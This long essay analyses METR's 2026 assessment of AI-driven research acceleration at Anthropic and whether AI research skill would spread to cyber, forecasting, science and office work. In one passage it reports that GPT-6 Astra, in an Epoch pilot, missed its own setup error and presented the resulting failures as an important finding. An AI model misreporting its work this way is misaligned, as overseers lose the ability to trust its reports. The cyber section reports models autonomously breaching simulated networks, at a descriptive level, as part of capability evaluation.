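By October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had up to late 2025, and AI was probably the main reason. Both judgements come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study so far of AI's effect on research at a leading company. Readers can partly check the speedup using METR's published analysis of benchmark scores, but they have to take AI's role in it largely on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence for that.

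### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It did not ask to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

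METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said such information could help other developers go faster. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

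METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

It is hard to say which way any bias would run. A high estimate is awkward for a company whose safety policy sets a limit on acceleration, but it may also impress investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that the exact size of the speedup was hard to determine.

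### What the benchmark scores show

METR's main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one score by placing models and tests on a common scale. A model scores high by passing tests that most other models fail. METR plotted each internal model at the date most Anthropic employees could first use it, so models the company never released appear on the same timeline as public ones.

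| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The earlier period runs from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic then progressed 1.9 times as fast, making as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at the earlier rate. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale.

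The estimate depends heavily on those assumptions. If a new model passes 80% of the hardest tests and the previous one passed 60%, the number of points that improvement is worth depends on how much harder the extra tests are, which nobody can observe directly. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR's confidence in a figure near 2 therefore depends partly on evidence it could not publish, and even with that evidence its team was not unanimous.

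METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate its later rise. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison misleading. Tuning is a serious concern for any index of this kind, because a company can raise its scores by training on tasks that resemble the tests. If Anthropic had started to do this more in late 2025, AECI would have risen faster without a matching rise in general ability. METR's second explanation suggests instead that Anthropic tunes less than other companies, but outsiders can't tell which is right.

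Scores for newer internal models suggest that progress did more than jump once, at Claude Mythos Preview. But *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), an informal reanalysis of METR's chart, found that such a jump also fits the data well if the slope after it is 1.63 times the slope before. In that case, progress did accelerate, but by less, and part of the apparent speedup was a one-off gain.

In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration across the industry. It fitted several curves to past data on four measures of capability, some with a constant rate of progress and some with a rising one. It then compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit, to avoid favoring a curve just because it was flexible enough to fit noise in the data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but the cause was the arrival of reasoning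 models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One good discovery by people can evidently speed up AI progress, so a steeper trend is not by itself a sign that AI is doing the research.

All these measures consist mainly of tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer or an expert can grade. Anthropic's models now pass so many of the tests that the results depend more and more on small differences between the few that remain. METR had the same difficulty with public models. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

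### Is AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its figures put the current pace at 1.9 times the old one, an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI's contribution alone would therefore make the pace about 1.7 times the old one, which matches the estimate from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

The 80% applies only to October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic had reached a similar view in April 2026, in a passage that andsoitis posted on Hacker News. The company attributed the faster progress to specific advances that human researchers had made without much help from the models of the time. If so, AI's share grew during 2026 as the models improved.

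The interviews show how AI might have become the main cause of the speedup. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. But another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers saw early signs of such contributions. So far, AI has sped up research mostly by helping people.

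METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That leaves the chips that Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers much more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. He uses a rule in which software progress is proportional to

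labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Suppose that software progress has tripled. If R&D compute only followed its old trend, labour must have become about 7.4 times as productive, and AI accounts for the whole increase. But software progress would also triple if labour and R&D compute each tripled relative to their trends. In that case, the extra labour alone would have raised software progress only 1.8-fold, about 40% of the increase. Tadepalli's own calculation also puts AI's share below 50%.

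This argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, and a company cannot always get the chips it wants. The objection is still important because the published evidence doesn't rule it out. METR's planned check of the company's compute might have helped, though it concerned the split between safety and capabilities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a single snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, which can't show how much the allocation has changed.

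If Anthropic gave researchers more chips only because AI had made them able to use more, then AI also indirectly caused the part of the acceleration that came from those chips. The distinction between more chips and more productive labour still matters for forecasting, because a company can move only so many chips from other uses to research, while better AI might keep raising the productivity of labour.

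More reinforcement learning is another candidate. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from which attempts succeed. Companies at first used only a small share of their compute for it, so they could expand it much faster than their total compute. If a company's training compute quadruples in a year and reinforcement learning goes from 1% of it to 10%, the compute for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold. Such growth cannot continue once the share is large.

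*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, used this to explain why the length of tasks models can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending. METR's finding about training compute does not fully answer this point, because a company can shift compute from one kind of training to another without increasing the total. METR saw figures for each kind of training, but they are not public.

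Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered similar explanations for the jump in spring 2026. Anthropic might have been catching up with its competitors, using more compute, or benefiting from models that had become better at working as agents. Todd doubted that AI's help with research was the main cause at that point. This fits METR's view that AI's share grew over time, but it also shows that the conclusion depends heavily on a few internal models from the following months.

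### From a doubling to a tenfold labour uplift

AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress, because their labour is only one input to better software, and better software is only one source of better models. Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI must speed up researchers.

Let *s* be the share of normal progress that comes from software, and let *m* be the number of times faster that software now improves. If hardware keeps its usual pace, then

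overall acceleration = *s* × *m* + (1 − *s*)

For the overall pace to double, software progress must speed up by a factor of *m* = 1 + 1/*s*, where *s* is software's share of normal progress. If that share is half, software has to improve three times as fast as normal. If it is two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration.

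Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important. On that assumption, research speed grows with the square root of labour if the supply of chips follows its old trend. Labour would have to become four times as productive to double the pace of software progress, and nine times as productive to triple it.

The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate, as the same formulas show when software supplies half of normal progress:

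| Overall acceleration due to AI | Software progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Every value in the first column is consistent with METR's evidence. The corresponding labour uplifts range from what useful coding tools would provide to an increase large enough to transform the company.

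Cotra then corrects for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, while the human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI's uplift has to keep rising just to hold progress at the new pace. Cotra concludes that after several months of faster progress, the uplift needed may be about 10, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

The size of this correction can be roughly estimated from Tadepalli's earlier estimates that software efficiency doubles every nine months and that each doubling requires about one doubling of research labour. In six months at three times the normal pace, software efficiency would go through two doublings instead of two-thirds of one. The extra one and a third doublings would raise the necessary uplift from 9 to about 23. At twice the normal pace, the necessary uplift would rise from 4 to about 6. Cotra's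 figure of 10 is between these two corrected values.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a bubble in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day that passes outside, so they do everything faster, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. Giving each researcher nine assistants, or any larger number, would probably not achieve the same speedup, because extra people have to coordinate and often duplicate one another's work.

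Kwa calculated in the other direction, starting from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, and got a labour uplift of only 2.8 and an overall acceleration of 1.4. Part of the difference arises because his data end in June 2026 and METR's end in October. His calculation also includes only AI's contribution to coding. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not the quality.

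The two approaches can therefore be reconciled at intermediate values. If AI speeds up research overall by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, the uplift required before Cotra's correction is between 3 and 6. That range doesn't depend on code output being a good measure of research or on METR's central estimate being exactly right. An uplift of 10 is possible but requires more assumptions.

### What researchers say about their own speed

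Anthropic's employees report a larger speedup than Cotra's estimate. According to Brinsa, they answered informal emoji polls on the company's chat system in October, saying on average that the best internal model sped up their own work about twelvefold. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the calculated tenfold speedup, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Earlier answers were much lower. An Anthropic system card from before Mythos Preview gave a median uplift of 2x among heavy users, with a mean above 3x. In April 2026, the company put the uplift from Mythos Preview at about 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, if this were literally true, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and trading it for employees who worked four times as fast, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. The essay called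 this very unlikely. By the same standard, a 12x uplift would let an employee do what used to be eight hours of work in 40 minutes.

A speedup that people report accurately can easily be much smaller in this sense. They remember the tasks where AI helped most, and they may compare the time their current work takes with the time it would have taken by hand, even if they would never have done it without AI. METR (2026) found a large gap of this kind in a survey of 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April. The median respondent said that AI made their work 3 times as fast, but the medians on several questions about the value of the work were only 1.4 to 2 times. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, a twelvefold gain in speed would mean roughly a sixfold to eightfold gain in value.

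The respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. Their answers were mostly consistent with one another, and METR found serious anomalies in only 3%, but the estimates could still all be too high. METR's own staff gave lower figures than other respondents, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged such speedups before.

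In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to reduce the time they needed by 24% and believed afterwards that it had reduced it by 20%.

The trial is now poor evidence about the size of the speedup, since its models were more than a year older than those in METR's survey and far weaker than Anthropic's current ones. Developers also had less to gain from AI on code they already knew thoroughly. The trial is still good evidence about the accuracy of self-reports. The true time was about 1.5 times what the developers believed, so they overestimated their speed by about half. The same proportional error would reduce a reported 12x speedup to 8x, which is still enormous.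 But nobody has measured how the error changes as the tools improve, and people have less reason to think carefully in an emoji poll than in a paid experiment.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but the tools had become so popular that many developers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most, which probably made the measured speedup too small.

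In results published in February, METR (2026) estimated that developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no speedup. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how much time they had spent on each task. METR concluded that AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but that the data didn't reliably show how much.

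Anthropic's more formal surveys have had problems too. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed employees about Claude Opus 4.6's abilities and used the answers as evidence that the model could not automate research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions offered too few options and the framing could influence the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from the model was very low, mainly because of other evidence, but said Anthropic should look for signs of substantial acceleration as well as full automation.

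Since September 2026, Anthropic has published the share of AI research and development that AI performs. This measure is harder to confuse with feeling productive, but it doesn't directly measure speed because, under Amdahl's law, the remaining human work can limit the overall speedup.

Figures for coding alone probably overstate how much AI speeds up research as a whole. According to Tom's Hardware, by mid-2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged and succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up from 26% six months earlier. In a recurring test of how much each new model can speed up training code, the speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Progress this fast makes a large gain in engineering productivity plausible, but it is much weaker evidence about research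 taste, which limits how much Anthropic gains from the extra code.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at double the earlier rate. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The threshold gives the difference between a speedup of 1.9 and one of 2 more importance than the measurements can support.

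In the less definite private version that Brinsa describes, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the unpublished figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

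METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

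The choice of baseline could decide whether Anthropic's speedup is above 2. METR compares recent progress with an average over about nineteen months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic went through a slow period before late 2025, as METR considers possible, its fastest earlier rate was higher than the average, and the ratio is lower. AECI's published range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to settle the question. It is already a surprise that Anthropic is close enough to 2 for such details to matter. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

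### Will the speedup continue to grow?

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A simple extrapolation by Cotra reaches superintelligence within a year if the gains compound. The public version does not show which constraints METR examined or how it ruled them out.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI is already better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He thinks it is only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that.

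Davidson considers each step of the feedback loop in turn. Better models have recently added much more research labour than he expected, so he now thinks that part of the loop is much stronger. The extra labour has also sped up progress without an immediate shortage of chips, though a shortage could still come later. Some of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a given amount of research. He takes this as a small sign that research effort yields more than he had thought. Anyone who attributes less of the acceleration to AI has to attribute more of it to this last source.

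METR's result does count against the most pessimistic views of how much chips limit research. For example, if the elasticity of substitution between chips and labour is 0.5 and the two have equal weights, extra labour can at most double the speed of research. In Cotra's calculation, software improves up to three times as fast, which would exceed that limit. But Tadepalli's objection applies here too, because extra chips for experiments would raise the limit.

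A milder bottleneck would hardly have shown up yet. Nine times as much labour makes research 3 times as fast with an elasticity of 1 and 2.6 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.8, and METR's measurements are far too imprecise to distinguish the two. The difference becomes large only at greater speedups. To make research ten times as fast on the same chips, a company would need 100 times as much labour with an elasticity of 1 and about 4,000 times as much with an elasticity of 0.8.

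## Would superhuman AI research bring superhuman skill in cyber, strategy and other fields?

The last gap in the original forecast includes the spread of skill from AI research to every other field, such as law, biology and military planning. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider this a fairly small extra step and guess that it is about half as hard as getting from the superhuman AI researcher to the superintelligent one. They expect many of the skills to transfer, especially if the company also trains its AI on exercises designed to teach general skills.

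The guess affects the forecast's timetable less than one might expect. If the extension takes two of those steps instead of half of one, the forecast's formula gives a last gap roughly four times as long, about eight months instead of two. The gap stays that short because the formula divides the work by a progress multiplier of 250 or more.

But an AI may have to wait for events outside the company to learn some things about other fields, and the multiplier does not speed up those events. If just 1% of the 95 human-only years in the last gap had to pass at ordinary speed, for example during a clinical trial or a negotiation, takeoff would last about eleven months longer. So the assumption depends mostly on how much an AI can learn about other fields without waiting.

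### How skill could spread

Lifland argues that the general judgement an AI gains from large software projects could carry over to other fields. AI researchers could also build new training for each field, as companies have done for coding.

How much skill in AI research carries over to other fields depends on which abilities they share. Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that software alone can drive a takeoff, argue that AI research needs so many different abilities that AI might automate much ordinary work first. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that it needs a broad set of abilities, but they expect AI to automate it early because AI companies have strong reasons to do so and easy access to the data, and because the work is mostly thinking. Whichever order is right, the breadth of AI research supports transfer, because an AI that has mastered it would have fewer abilities left to learn for other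 fields.

New training works best in fields like coding, where a computer can check the answers and a model can make thousands of attempts a day. Training is much harder in fields where results take years, as with a new drug or a company's strategy, or where experts rely on knowledge they have never written down. It is also slow where testing an idea takes physical work. A company can have another AI model grade work in these fields, but only if that model can recognise good work.

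How the company built its superhuman AI researcher also matters. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that research, unlike engineering, may require learning from little data, and that this ability may come more from a model's design and learning algorithm than from the particular tasks it trained on. An AI that learns this efficiently should pick up medicine or diplomacy from comparatively few examples. An AI that became a great researcher through millions of practice projects might not master a field like military strategy, where nobody can provide that much practice.

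No existing model is a superhuman AI researcher, so we can't test the assumption directly, but current results can show which fields have improved along with coding and which have lagged.

### Coding

The best-known measure of coding skill is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate changes with the time people took. The time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

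In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* reported tenfold yearly growth, which means a doubling about every three and a half months. The models then became too capable for the test to measure reliably. Most of the original tasks had taken human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, it acknowledged that this too had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. In May it added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model passes nearly every task, its success curve crosses 50% at a task length where there are hardly any tasks, so a few extra failures can change the result a lot. METR's measurements therefore can't show how much the stronger models of late 2026 have improved.

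A 16-hour horizon also shows less ability than it seems to. The people in METR's comparison had no previous knowledge of the project, so the horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in that time than to what an experienced employee could. Skill is uneven even within METR's tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. METR also found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

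METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a field's horizon is a hundredth of coding's and doubles equally fast. Reaching coding's present level would take between six and seven doublings, or about 23 months at the early-2026 pace. If a takeoff made progress in every field five times as fast, it would take less than five months. The uneven levels are therefore compatible with a one-year takeoff, provided the lagging fields speed up too. They might not if they lag because feedback is slow.

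### Cyber

Hacking has much in common with coding, and a model can easily check whether an attack has worked. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skill by giving them simulated networks to break into without human help.

| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
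| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones simulation has 32 steps and takes human professionals about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. No model had completed it before April 2026. GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulations, which suggested that the gains were not limited to one company's models (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). A newer version of Mythos Preview then doubled the April version's success rate on The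 Last Ones, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AISI then built harder networks. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding between two releases less than two months apart. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the 12 successes for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its median run took 15.4 hours, longer than the five in that headline, and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

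The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the safeguards that the public versions of the models have. AISI had pointed out that earlier simulations had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and lacked recent security updates. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI noted that a larger budget, better tools or a human guide could have improved the results.

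AISI gave the models only a goal. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments, combined what they learned and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. AI researchers work much the same way. This is some of the best evidence that a general ability to investigate can be useful in more than one field, although cybersecurity and AI research are closely related.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, where the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite, so these results are not evidence of skill beyond the best human hackers.

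### Forecasting and strategy

Two prominent sceptics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that few real-world tasks leave as much room for superhuman performance as chess does. In many others, they say, chance limits how well anyone can do, and trained people are already near that limit. Good strategy depends partly on forecasting, and they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

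In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). No AI had won it before. Another Metaculus test that year was closer to the sceptics' claim. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but it was 20 points a year before that.

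So far, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held, since a tie is not a meaningful win for AI. If professionals are near the limit of what anyone can predict, the bots should now stop gaining on them. If the bots instead pull clearly ahead during 2027, the limit is higher than the sceptics thought. The two close results in 2026 slightly favour a limit, but two seasons are too few to show whether the bots have reached one or only paused. Even bots that are no more accurate than professionals could be far more useful, because they can answer thousands of questions at once.

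The bots' rapid progress also shows that slow feedback doesn't always prevent training. A forecast may take months to prove right or wrong, but developers can train a model on old questions if it hasn't seen the answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest a similar exercise for research taste, in which a model whose training data stops six months ago predicts the most promising breakthroughs since then. This only works where people have already recorded the outcomes, and there have been thousands of elections and company results but far fewer wars between nuclear powers.

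Strategy also involves acting, often against opponents who react. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs. Those runs were at the base difficulty, and the game has clear rules, fast results and no human opponent. The result shows that models can learn to plan many moves ahead, but it is weak evidence about diplomacy or war. Anticipating an opponent was one weakness of the internal agents METR tested in early 2026, though newer models may have improved.

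Business gives an AI real customers and competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a profitable company and do original academic research, among other things, and called the model "jagged AGI". "Jagged" means that a model is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. One person's trial can show that a model is capable of surprising things, but not how often it would beat an experienced manager.

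### Mathematics and science

Mathematics is well suited to AI training because a computer can check many answers and practice needs no laboratory. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index. It scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

GPT-6.2 Astra has a similar profile. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they rated it poor at software engineering. So the best model at coding is not always the best at everything else, and a company's choice of training evidently matters a lot.

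But these differences between fields are small compared with the progress a takeoff would involve. GPT-6 Astra's scores for mathematics and software engineering are six points apart, and its overall index score is four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the scales are comparable, a field that lags by six points is only one or two model releases behind. This supports Kokotajlo and Lifland's view for fields with good tests.

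The natural sciences are a mixed case. Theoretical physics resembles mathematics, and Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 solved two of its open problems. Biology, however, needs experiments. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their targets when OpenAI had them made and tested. An 11% success rate can be very useful in this kind of work, but finding the 35 required testing all 322, because the model could not predict which would succeed. Superhuman AI researchers might build a model with a much better success rate, but they would still need laboratory results to train it and to check whether it worked. A protein that attaches to its target is also only an early step towards a drug.

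### Work without an answer key

Most professional work has no automatic test. Epoch AI therefore tested models on its staff's regular work, including designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Its researchers graded the results by the standard they expect of employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with averages of 65%. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It missed its mistake and presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

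The AI could design, run and write up an experiment, but it drew the wrong conclusion from the result. This error is especially relevant to takeoff because research taste includes interpreting results correctly. The weakness would therefore matter inside an AI company as well as outside it.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer ones. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

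The result is less bleak for AI than "none on any task" sounds, partly because Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably. Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will always consist of tasks that models fail. The Claude models also seem to be improving quickly. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable gained 17 points with one new version. But Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to automating the work, because it may have met the easier requirements first.

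The 17-point difference between two models with similar benchmark scores is evidence against the idea of one general skill that rises in every field together. The models differ in something that matters for Epoch's work but that the index hardly measures.

Hong also found that models rated their own output above better work by people. This could slow the spread of skill to fields without an answer key. A company training a model in such a field may have to use an AI grader, since people are too slow and expensive to grade millions of attempts. If the grader rates AI work above better human work, training will reinforce the faults that people object to. Superhuman AI researchers might find a way around this, perhaps by training graders on a smaller number of expert judgements. But they would first have to notice the problem, and the faulty grader's high scores would hide it.

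Two wider tests also show rapid improvement from a low level. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio, and people judge whether a client would accept the result. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did 15.8% of the projects at least as well as a paid professional, compared with 2.5% for the best agent at the index's launch. Fable 5 is now several versions old, so the current figure is probably higher.

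ORGWorld tests agents on something closer to an office job, using simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they must follow the organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The large spread suggests that this skill does not come automatically with general ability, but also that a company can add it quickly once it knows how.

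### Skill and effect on the world

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that people and organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, limited by how fast organisations can change and, in dangerous uses, by the need for safety. They also argue that better tools make people more capable, so an AI that beats an unaided person would not necessarily beat the better-equipped people it would compete with.

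Erdil and Barnett give a related economic reason to expect slow effects. They cite estimates that research and development explains only about 20% of labour productivity growth, while most of the rest comes from giving each worker more equipment and other capital. Better ideas alone would therefore not transform the economy in a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that most of AI's value may eventually come from uses other than research, but that automated research could still quickly produce enormous capabilities.

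The two sides are partly answering different questions. The one-year scenario is about what an AI inside a company can do, and the AI would be just as capable if a hospital took ten years to adopt it. Slow adoption counts against the scenario only in cases where the AI has to be in use to learn, as with the honking fault in Waymo's taxis. Medicine, management and diplomacy probably have many faults that only show up in use, while mathematics has very few.

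Hong and colleagues suggest that AI has had less economic effect than its benchmark scores would imply because work that falls slightly short of the required standard is often of little use. If a person has to find and fix the mistakes in every piece of work, AI saves little time. Once it reaches the standard, an employer can hand over the whole task. On this account, part of the delay in adoption would disappear as models improved, and AI could reach the standard for many tasks within a short period, but laws, contracts and habits would still need to change.

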